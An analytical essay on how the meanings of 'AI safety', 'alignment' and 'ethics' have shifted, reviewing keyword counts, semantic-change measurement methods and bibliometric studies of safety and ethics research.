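The chance of containing the word would be 5% for a blog post of 1,000 words and 39% for a paper of 10,000 words, even though the company's vocabulary was the same in both. A fair comparison would again divide by the total number of words.

"Absorbed" could also mean that OpenAI dealt with ethical subjects such as bias but filed them under safety. This reading is more plausible, because the "Ethics & Safety" label covered dozens of articles that never mention ethics, and the InstructGPT paper tested for social bias as part of evaluating alignment. But a keyword count can't test it, because an article can discuss bias at length without using the word "ethics". Someone would have to classify each year's articles by subject and check whether the subjects stayed the same while the labels changed.

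The further charge of "ethics-washing" has less support. Wilfley and colleagues use the term for cases where a company treats ethics as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint. The word "ethics" appeared on OpenAI's website only about two dozen times in ten years, so it can't have done much for the company's reputation. The charge might fit "safety" or "responsible" better, but it would also need evidence of what the company did. Wilfley and colleagues leave the comparison between OpenAI's statements and its practices to future research.

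### A post that changed its label

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about how it hoped to handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. Wilfley and colleagues checked old copies of the page in the Internet Archive and found that OpenAI had first labelled it "Safety & Alignment". By the time of their study the label was just "Safety". The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, saved in March 2026, also has the shorter label, but the label's link still ends in "safety-alignment".

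OpenAI may still have treated the post's subject as alignment when it changed the label. In the body of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, "safety" appears five times and "alignment" three times, and the company promises to develop new alignment techniques as its models become more powerful. It also still uses the word in the title of a page, *How we think about safety and alignment*. It may have shortened the label just to tidy its menus.

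The change is a serious problem for anyone counting labels, though, because it altered the record of an earlier year. A researcher who collected the website's labels in 2025 would find a 2023 post labelled "Safety" and no sign that it had once been labelled "Alignment". Wilfley and colleagues counted 2 news articles labelled "Safety" in 2022 and 13 in 2023, but those are the labels as they stood in July 2025. OpenAI can also edit the text of old posts. In October 2025 it added a note to this one saying that its description of the company's structure was out of date. The safest corpus is therefore one archived when the posts were published.

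Grouping word forms takes some judgement. In the same post, OpenAI says its structure "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". A count of every form of "align" would include this sentence, though it has nothing to do with making an AI pursue the right goals.

Counts also give every mention the same weight. In 2024, when "safety" peaked on its website, OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that the change appeared in the company's tax filing for that year. OpenAI had revised the statement repeatedly, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Removing one adverb would hardly affect a count of hundreds of mentions of safety, but a mission statement states an organisation's purpose, so the removal may matter more than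 dozens of passing references elsewhere.

### Counts from other companies and from governments

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, counted keywords in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they do give a total, of 97,896 words. Safety and its related forms appeared 184 times, alignment 42 times and ethics 4 times. That works out at about 1,880, 430 and 40 mentions per million words. (They put the share of all their keywords together at .004%, but 391 mentions in 97,896 words is 0.4%.)

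Like the OpenAI study, they found that companies write about safety far more than ethics. But companies differed: OpenAI's reports mentioned safety 108 times and alignment 23 times, while DeepSeek's mentioned safety once and alignment 14 times. Some of their word groups are too loose, since they counted "account" towards accountability and "responsiveness" towards responsibility. This matters less for safety, whose group contained only "safety" and "safe".

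European officials have favoured a different vocabulary. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched the European Union's legal database for documents from January 2018 to April 2025 that contained any of fifteen phrases. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 documents and "ethical AI" in 53, while "safe AI" appeared in a small and steady number each year from 2019. EU officials therefore made some use of the language of ethics, which was nearly absent from OpenAI's website. But a search for "safe AI" misses the more usual phrase "AI safety", so the study probably understates how often officials wrote about safety. Deoda and Natani also collected only documents that contained one of their phrases, so their counts can't show what share of all EU documents used each one. "Trustworthy AI" peaked in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act and other bodies responded with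 many opinions and reports, so part of the peak may only reflect the larger number of documents published.

A count of zero is easier to interpret because it is zero percent of any total. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that the G7 group of wealthy democracies issued in 2025. He also read the statement and found that it mostly neglected the possibility that AI could malfunction or do harm, so the topic had mostly disappeared along with the word. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had covered such risks at length. Companies and governments can evidently move in opposite directions, since "safety" appeared hundreds of times on OpenAI's website in the first seven months of 2025.

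Parliamentary debates would be a good place to look next, because parliaments publish complete, dated records. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches on all subjects from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work became more common but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Because the analysis concerns jobs, it doesn't show whether politicians have swapped "ethics" for "safety", but the same method could.

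## How changes of meaning are measured in text

Wilfley and colleagues could separate the two meanings of "policy" on OpenAI's website by looking only at the words next to it. The senses of "alignment" are harder to separate because they share many neighbouring words. A paper on superintelligence and a paper on polite chatbots may both mention models, goals and human values. Computational linguists have methods that use many neighbouring words at once. These methods all rely on the assumption that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so if a word's contexts have changed, its meaning probably has too. That inference can fail in several ways, some of them especially likely with AI terms.

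### One vector for each word

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky trained a separate set of embeddings for each decade of several large text collections, most of which go back to about 1800. One of their methods, word2vec, adjusts each word's 300 numbers to predict which other words appear within four words of it. We can picture these numbers as an arrow, or vector, in a space of 300 dimensions, where the arrows for words that occur in similar contexts point in similar directions.

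The arrow for "broadcast" in the 1900s can't be compared directly with its arrow in the 1990s. The angles between arrows within a decade are meaningful, but training involves chance, so the direction of the whole set is arbitrary, like the orientation of a map that doesn't mark north. Before looking for words that have moved, we have to rotate one decade's set until its arrows match the other's as closely as possible.

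The usual way to do this is a calculation called orthogonal Procrustes. Let *W*(*t*) be a table of all the word vectors from period *t*, with one column for each word. The calculation finds

*R* = the matrix *Q* that minimises ‖*QW*(*t*) − *W*(*t*+1)‖, subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables' entries. The condition *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I* (where *I* is the identity matrix) permits only rotations and reflections, which leave the angles between words in the same period unchanged. So *R* is the rotation or reflection that brings the two periods as close together as possible. This works only if most words have kept their meanings, because the alignment relies on those words to match the two periods.

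The last step is to compare a word's rotated early vector, *x*, with its later one, *y*, by cosine distance:

distance(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*) ÷ (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. With only two dimensions, a word that moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) would have a distance of 0.4.

Hamilton and colleagues tested their methods on 28 shifts that historians of language already knew, such as "broadcast" changing from scattering seed to transmitting radio signals. In a collection of 850 billion words from English books, word2vec got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. In a cleaner collection of 410 million words, it got 87.5% right, and only half were significant. The literature on AI safety is probably smaller still, especially in its early years, so a real change in one of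 its terms could easily go undetected.

They also used each method to list the ten words that had moved furthest in English fiction over the twentieth century, and judged seven of the ten from word2vec to be real changes of meaning. Another method picked out "male", a word that has kept its meaning but now appears in discussions of gender equality, which were rare in 1900. "Safety" could move in the same way if AI researchers kept the same concept but used it to discuss new machines.

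### One vector for each use

A single vector for each word averages all its uses. If half the papers in a collection use "alignment" for an AI's goals and half for comparing strands of DNA, the vector ends up somewhere in between and represents neither. Newer language models avoid this by producing a separate vector for each occurrence, based on the surrounding text. If an early period has *N*₁ occurrences with vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and a later one has *N*₂ occurrences with vectors *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, one can measure the distance between every early use and every late use and take the mean:

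average pairwise distance = (1 ÷ *N*₁*N*₂) × Σᵢ Σⱼ distance(*e*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ)

The average pairwise distance can be high even when a word's meaning hasn't changed, because the word may have had several senses all along. Suppose, as a simplification, that two uses have a distance of 0 if they share a sense and 1 if they don't. A word with three senses whose shares are 20%, 50% and 30% in both periods hasn't changed. But the chance that a random early use and a random late use have different senses is 1 − (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²), so the average pairwise distance is 0.62. A word with the same single sense in both periods would score 0.

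### Counting senses

Another approach is to sort the uses into senses and compare how common each sense is in the two periods. A program can do the sorting by grouping vectors that lie close together, though the groups may reflect topic or style as much as meaning. The sorting can also be based on human judgments. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition for programs that detect changes of meaning, which needed an answer key that didn't come from a program. Annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related its meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program then grouped the uses, as far as it could, so that pairs rated 3 or 4 fell in the same group and pairs rated 1 or 2 fell in different ones. Each group counted as a sense, so nobody had to write definitions.

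Here is an invented example for "alignment", with the share of its uses that belong to each of three senses.

| Sense | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an advanced AI the right goals | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Training a chatbot to follow instructions | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a chatbot's answers inoffensive | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A common measure of the difference between two such lists of shares, *P* and *Q*, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, *H*, which measures how unpredictable the sense of a randomly chosen use is:

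*H*(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

In the example, *M* is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The entropies of *M*, *P* and *Q* are about 1.485, 0.922 and 1.485 bits, so the divergence is 1.485 − 0.461 − 0.743, or about 0.28 bits.

The scale runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two periods have no sense in common. If we draw one use at random from an equal mix of early and late uses, we need one bit of information to know which period it came from, and learning its sense gives us 0.28 bits on average. Schlechtweg and colleagues report the square root of the divergence, which would be about 0.53 here, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

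A divergence of 0.28 does not mean that 28% of the word's meaning has changed. Swapping the early and late columns gives the same value, so the divergence can't show which way the word moved. With samples of 100 uses from each period, chance alone would produce only about 0.007 bits on average, so we could be confident that the samples differ, though we wouldn't know why.

The divergence also depends heavily on how we divide the senses. Paul Christiano regards training present models to do what they are asked as an early form of the original alignment problem. Someone who agrees might merge the first two rows of the table, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in the early period and 0.7 and 0.3 in the late period. The divergence then falls from 0.28 to about 0.05. David Krueger, who objects to calling both things alignment, would keep the rows apart. The two sides could therefore apply the same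 formula to the same texts and reach opposite conclusions about whether the word had changed much.

Entrants in the competition also had to judge whether each word had gained or lost a sense, which is a separate question. For the modern languages, a sense counted as new if it had at most two uses in the early sample and at least five in the late one, out of about 100 in each. By that rule, our invented "alignment" gained no senses, because each of its smaller senses already had about ten of every 100 early uses. The German word *Eintagsfliege*, which means a mayfly or something equally short-lived, is a real example of a word that kept much the same senses while its dominant one changed. One of its two main senses rose from 12 uses in the early sample to 85 in the late one, and the other fell from 45 to 6.

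### Breadth and severity

Psychologists have developed separate measures for the two forms of concept creep. In horizontal creep, a word spreads to new kinds of harm. They measure this by breadth, which is how varied the word's uses are within one period. In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) took 50 random sentences containing a given word from each decade of psychology abstracts. They computed a vector for each use of the word from the surrounding words, then averaged the similarity between all pairs of vectors. Lower similarity means greater breadth. They repeated the sampling ten times to limit the effect of a few unusual sentences.

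"Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, while "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. "Trauma" had risen most steeply in frequency, but its breadth had hardly changed. Vylomova and colleagues named "safety" as a concept to test next, though they had psychology in mind, not AI.

Breadth can stay the same even when a word's main sense changes. On the same crude assumption as before, the breadth of our invented "alignment" rises from 0.34 to 0.62 because its uses become more evenly spread over the three senses. But if the first sense had fallen from 80% to 10% while the second rose from 10% to 80%, the breadth would be 0.34 in both periods, even though most people now meant something else by the word. Anyone looking for a takeover of a term therefore needs the share of each sense as well as the breadth.

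Vertical creep needs a measure of severity. Baes and colleagues used published ratings of nearly 14,000 English words, for which American volunteers had scored how calm or agitated each word made them feel, from 1 to 9. If a rated word *c* has a score of *a*(*c*) and appears *n*(*c*, *t*) times within five words of the target word in year *t*, the target's intensity in that year is

intensity(*t*) = Σ *n*(*c*, *t*) × *a*(*c*) ÷ Σ *n*(*c*, *t*).

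A falling severity score suggests that people are applying the word to milder things. In *The semantic inflation of “trauma” in psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues measured severity in about 826,000 abstracts from 1970 to 2017 and found that "trauma" had come to appear in less severe contexts. Together with the 2019 result, this suggests that "trauma" crept vertically but hardly horizontally, although the two studies covered different periods.

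This measure suits psychology better than AI. Researchers often write about catastrophe in dry phrases such as "loss of control" or "inadequate oversight", which volunteers would probably find fairly calm. A measure based on adjectives may work better. Baes and colleagues counted how often words such as "severe", "serious" and "major" came before "mental illness" in psychology abstracts, on the theory that people add them when the plain term has become too mild. This use became more common, then less common. The move from "AI safety" to "existential safety" looks like a similar attempt to strengthen a term, and researchers could test this by counting how often "existential" or "catastrophic" comes before "safety" each year.

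### Rare words and shuffled texts

A vector based on a handful of sentences is unreliable, so a rare word's meaning may seem to change a lot between periods by chance. Hamilton and colleagues proposed a law that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) suspected that much of this difference came from the method and devised a simple check.

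One study took 10 million five-word sequences a year from twentieth-century English fiction and shuffled them among the decades. Each artificial decade then contained an even mixture of the whole century, so no word could have changed its meaning between them. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real texts and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. Frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in measured change in the real texts and 56% in the shuffled ones, so most of the apparent effect of frequency is not genuine, though some of it may be.

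The average word also "changed" in the shuffled texts, although less than in the real ones. Every measured distance therefore includes some noise, and a researcher who reports that "alignment" moved by 0.3 should also report how far it moves when the dates are scrambled. This matters for AI terms because few papers used "alignment" for an AI's goals in 2015 and many do now, so its early vector would be much less reliable than its recent one.

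Another useful control is a comparison word with a stable meaning. Baes and colleagues chose "perception" because they expected it to change only at a steady background rate. In psychology abstracts, it broadened along with "mental health" and "mental illness". In general American texts, it also broadened, while "mental health" narrowed. The trends for the two mental health terms were mostly stronger than those for "perception", but part of the broadening in psychology may reflect a general change in how psychologists write abstracts. A study of "AI safety" would need similar comparison words from the AI literature.

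### Older senses of the same word

"Alignment" had other technical meanings long before it was used for an AI's goals. In machine translation, word alignment means matching each word of a sentence to its counterpart in another language, such as "apple" to "pomme". Biologists align DNA sequences. Hamilton and colleagues use "align" for rotating one decade's vectors to match another's. A program that compared papers on language technology from 2010 and 2025 might well report that "alignment" had moved from translation to human values. That would be true of the average use, even if no translation researcher had changed what they meant by the word.

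The older senses are common enough to obscure the newer one in word counts. Language Log's *Alignment* gives rough counts of Google's research results for the word, which rise from 19,000 for 1970–1974 to 1.22 million for 2010–2014 and then fall to 967,000 for 2020–2024. The count peaked just as researchers on advanced AI were adopting the word, so they can't have caused the rise. "Safety" has a similar problem, since computer scientists also write about memory safety, a property of programming languages.

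Unrelated senses can be filtered out before measuring change, but a crude filter would also remove relevant uses. If we kept only the exact phrase "AI alignment", we would lose papers that describe a model as "aligned with human preferences", and the newer usage may be most common in those papers. Someone therefore has to read a sample of what the filter removes.

### New authors

Changes in who is writing cause the error that matters most for the dispute over AI terms. Suppose an early community writes 100 papers a year containing a term and uses it in its original sense in 90% of them. Later, newcomers write another 900 papers a year and use the original sense in only 10% of theirs. Each group now writes 90 papers using the original sense, for a total of 180 out of 1,000. The overall share has fallen from 90% to 18%, though no early author has changed how they use the term.

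If the term has just one other sense, the divergence between the two periods is about 0.42 bits, which is larger than in the "alignment" example. Embeddings trained on all the papers would also show a large shift. The same calculation can also hide a real change among the people who first used the term. If the early authors do change, and now use the original sense in only half of their papers, the overall share is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%, which is only four percentage points lower than if they had not changed.

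In general, the overall share of a sense is

*s* = Σ *a*(*g*) × *u*(*g*),

where *a*(*g*) is the fraction of papers that come from group *g* and *u*(*g*) is the share of that group's papers that use the sense. Either factor can move the total, so a researcher has to measure both.

A change in the mix of texts can look like a change of meaning. Hamilton and colleagues had this problem when they looked for the most-changed words in Google's full collection of English books. Scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books had changed, so the researchers switched to fiction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a difference between venues that could have the same effect on "ethics". At NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, nearly half of the papers on ethics concern privacy. At FAccT and AIES, which specialise in the social effects of AI, ethics papers are spread across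 governance, participation and accountability. If a collection of papers drew more heavily on the machine-learning conferences each year, "ethics" would seem to drift towards privacy even if every researcher kept using the word as before.

### How well the methods agree with people

Thirty-three teams entered the 2020 competition and made 186 submissions, covering English, German, Latin and Swedish. The answer key was based on about 100,000 human judgements. The best team correctly identified whether a word had gained or lost a sense 68.7% of the time on average, while a program that always answered "no change" would have scored 57.6%. Teams also ranked words by how much they had changed, and the best average correlation with the human ranking was 0.527, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Most of the top teams used the older method of giving each word one vector, which surprised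 Schlechtweg and colleagues. They had tried to choose words so that frequency would not help predict the answers, but some programs' answers still had correlations above 0.8 with frequency.

The competition's English test had only 37 words, too few to show precisely how good any method is. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that a correlation of 0.5 on 37 words is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.71. They also found mistakes in the texts, such as the verb in "without landing" labelled as the noun "land". The answer key missed at least one apparent change, in which the German word *Seminar*, used for a university department, came to mean the courses it teaches as well. Because the competition compared only two periods, a program could do well without being able to identify when a change began, which people often argue about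 with AI terms.

In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) ran a test closer to the case of AI. They took technical terms from abstracts in astrophysics and in speech and language processing, and asked an expert in each field which terms had changed meaning since 2010. Cosine distance and average pairwise distance had almost no correlation with the experts' answers. A simple measure of growth in a term's popularity correlated better, at 0.39 in astrophysics and 0.18 in language processing. The test may have favoured that measure, since the researchers had picked many of the candidate terms for their rising frequency.

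A more elaborate measure compares the average vectors of the two periods while allowing for how scattered the individual uses are. In astrophysics, the expert had marked 15 of its 20 highest-ranked terms as changed. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the period labels 1,000 times for each term to see how often chance would produce an equally large difference. Across the full list of terms, however, neither version had a correlation above 0.17 with the experts' answers. These methods may be good for choosing which terms to examine, but they can't yet establish whether a particular term has changed.

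People don't agree very well either. Liu and colleagues asked additional specialists in language processing to label the terms as outside the field, stable or changed, and on average two of them chose the same label 56% of the time. For the terms that an expert had marked as changed, agreement was only 19%. Three language models matched that expert on between 52% and 67% of terms, depending on the model and the field. The models therefore agreed with the expert about as often as another specialist would, but this is stronger evidence that the task is difficult than that the models are good at it.

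Language models may do better with a narrower question, such as whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, but a specialised program can still be preferable. Baes and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Periti and Tahmasebi in which XL-LEXEME, a smaller model trained for that question, beat GPT-4.

If specialists disagree this much about an uncontroversial subject, people can disagree in good faith about whether "AI safety" has changed its meaning. Changes in AI terms may be even harder to judge, because the people best qualified to do so often belong to one of the communities in the dispute.

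### A study that would follow the same authors

A limited search of preprints found no study that uses embeddings or counts of word senses to track "AI safety" or "alignment" over time, although one may exist. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) comes fairly close because it sorts papers by how they define alignment. It found 32 that treat alignment as safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to trick the model. But it describes the current literature and does not measure change.

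Methods for measuring changes of meaning in text already exist. The most important part of a study of these terms would be a fixed panel of authors. Researchers could find everyone who used "AI safety" or "alignment" in the relevant sense several times before 2019 and was still publishing in 2026. They would assign each person to a community based only on where those early texts appeared, not on anything the person said later. They would then compare each person's early and recent uses, much as the psychiatric studies of the DSM compared diagnoses of the same patients. They would group newcomers separately by the year they arrived.

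The texts should include blog posts as well as papers, since much of the early discussion of alignment took place online. The researchers should use copies saved at the time, and take one randomly chosen use from each author in each period so that a few prolific writers don't dominate. With 100 authors in a panel, an estimated share of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

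Readers from each community would then rate pairs of uses on the four-point scale without seeing the author or the date. Phan-Tat and colleagues suggest having a language model make trial judgements that experts then check and correct, which would make it practical to cover many years instead of two. The researchers should publish each community's ratings separately. If ethics researchers and existential-risk researchers group the same sentences into different senses, averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement that the study is about.

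Researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they look at the results. Otherwise, almost any change in the measurements could count as support for one of the explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction for early authors | Prediction for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers brought other senses with them | The share of each sense stays about the same | Mostly other senses from the start |
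| Early authors broadened the word | The original sense continues and others join it | A similar mixture |
| Early authors gave the word up | They use it less and move the original sense to another term, such as "existential safety" | Mostly other senses |
| The machines changed but the concept did not | The contexts change, but readers still rate early and late uses as closely related | The same |

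More than one of these could be true, in different communities or years. The predictions should include numbers, such as that the early authors' share of the original sense will stay within ten percentage points of where it began. The researchers should also run every measure on texts with shuffled dates and on comparison words such as "dataset". Liu and colleagues found that "dataset" had become far more common in language processing without changing its meaning.

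A serious weakness of a fixed panel is that it can leave out authors who stopped using a word, or left the field, because they were unhappy with what had happened to it. A study that counted only people who still write "AI safety" would miss them. The panel therefore has to include everyone who used the term early and still publishes, whatever words they use now. The only way to learn the views of those who no longer publish may be to ask them.

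## What papers and benchmarks labelled "safety" contain, and who writes them

Researchers can also study work labelled "safety" by sorting papers by subject, tracing who wrote them together, and examining what the field's benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) measure. The results depend heavily on which subjects the researchers count as safety, and research teams have made very different choices.

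### Sorting 69,290 papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About 76% of the papers came from four machine-learning conferences, 21% from three conferences on language technology, and 2.5% from three on ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro classified the papers with language models, because a keyword search for "alignment" matches papers on aligning images as well as papers on aligning values. One model put each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It labelled doubtful cases as ethics or safety, so that few relevant papers would be lost. Another model then reviewed the 8,374 candidates, and they dropped those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182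 safety papers.

The table shows how some subjects grew. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the last row is an estimate from rounded figures.

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
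| Safety papers on agent foundations | about 6 (0.09%) | about 8 (0.04%) |

Papers on safety overtook papers on ethics in 2025. Their sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Ethics papers grew too, nearly quadrupling in number and rising slightly as a share of all accepted papers. Papers on race grew at about the same rate as the rest of ethics. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers on ethics fell, to 4.2% in 2025.

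Silva and Oduro see these results as evidence of exclusion. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, the usual definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They stated in advance what would prove them wrong and what they expected to find, including that papers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem.

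As predicted, 245 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the vocabulary of ethics. Another 6 used neither vocabulary, and only 3 used that of safety, alone or alongside ethics. Even when a safety measure caused the harm, researchers rarely called it a safety problem. In several papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, disadvantaged speakers of African American English, and they presented this as an ethical issue.

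Researchers on racial bias have hardly used the word "safety" at these conferences. This is some of the best evidence on whether people who study bias have taken over the word, as Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected. Most fairness research still goes by that name, and over half the papers on race appeared at the three small ethics conferences. The ethics researchers' charge of capture is more about attention and influence than vocabulary, so counting papers can test only a small part of it.

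### The definition came first

Silva and Oduro told the language models that "safety" covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took this definition from research agendas and from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, because those frameworks determine which risks oblige a company to act. The definition doesn't match every framework, since NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

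They also told the models to class social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. A paper on the hiring program that marks women down would therefore almost certainly count as ethics, even if its authors thought of it as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the separation of race from safety is partly a result of how they defined the labels, and offer three measures they consider independent of the labels.

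One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, isn't really independent, because the rule about social bias had already put most such papers in the ethics class. The venues where papers on race appeared are better evidence, because conferences chose their papers without knowing how Silva and Oduro would label them. The vocabulary of the abstracts is the most direct evidence, but the model that judged it had already received each paper's class and the definitions, which may have influenced its answers.

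Silva and Oduro also found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, compared with 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1.8%). At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named these communities, so the general rarity of such papers doesn't explain the zero by itself. The definition of safety might explain much of it, because a category that leaves out most research on bias will contain few papers about the people whom bias harms.

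They checked the labels by having a model from another company repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central enough to keep a paper. But most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement. Kappa was much higher, at 0.91, for the labels for naming Black communities. One of the two researchers also judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original label in 96. These checks suggest that the models applied the definitions fairly consistently, but they can't show that the definitions were right, since both models used the same ones.

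### Diluted, not displaced

Agent foundations, one of the field's founding subjects, is the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and choose, including whether they would let people correct them. MIRI did much of the early work on it. The subject fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. It seems to have nearly disappeared, which might alarm people who worry about human extinction.

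Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers to 0.6% of 1,282, but the number of papers on it probably rose slightly, from 6 to about 8, while the rest of safety research grew far more. The conferences also grew, so the subject's share of all accepted papers fell by only about half. With so few papers, even that drop could be chance. The average safety paper can change without anyone abandoning the subject, just as an influx of new authors can change a word's average meaning.

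The newer papers are not mainly about catastrophe either. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Silva and Oduro classified only 28 of the 2,182 papers as being about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

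That figure probably understates interest in catastrophe. A researcher may study a model's internal workings because she fears that future models will deceive people, but her paper would count as interpretability. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on extreme risk appears. Still, only 11% of the safety papers' abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, not counting general references to catastrophe, compared with 78% for ethics. At these conferences, "safety" mostly labels technical work on language models, and neither side describes the field well.

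### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied what papers are about and who writes them. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as purely safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

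Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same group, a measure called homophily, and described this as a schism.

Whether 83.1% is high depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose a fraction *p* of researchers work on safety and everyone else works on ethics. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the expected homophily would be

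*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With two equal groups, chance would give 50%. If nine out of ten researchers worked on safety, chance would give 82% (0.81 + 0.01), and a figure of 83.1% would show almost no separation. Roytburg and Miller's groups were similar in size, with 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors, so chance would give about 51%. The 83.1% result is about two-thirds of the way from chance to complete separation. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times and found that chance was very unlikely to produce such a high figure.

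Some of the separation comes from the labelling, however. A co-written paper counts towards both authors' labels, which makes those labels more likely to match. Suppose every author wrote two papers, a coin toss decided the subject of each, and another toss labelled anyone who had written one of each. Two co-authors would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody preferred colleagues from their own field. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share.

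Mixed authors, who use terms from both fields, made up 51% of the regular authors in the network. The published percentages fit a count with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to a side. Such a large share makes it hard to describe the two fields as completely estranged, although some keywords, such as "testing" and "transparency", are so general that matching both lists may not mean much.

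The distances between researchers also make the split look milder. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links. This was true of 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. The figure for the mixed pairs is below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but by this measure ethics researchers are still slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

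Even complete separation would not show that the two groups mean different things by "safety", since surgeons at two hospitals may never write a paper together and still mean the same thing by "infection". Co-authors can also disagree about a word in their own title, as a lawyer and an engineer might about "safe". Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas can travel in other ways. Their network suggests that neither community has simply moved into the other's field, but it doesn't show which has a better claim to the word.

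### Why the reviews disagree

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a much broader field than Silva and Oduro do. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They chose 383 of the nearly 2,800 results and sorted them into eight types of risk.

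The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a program classify images badly. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers directly about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition, and that its common association with existential risk is misleading.

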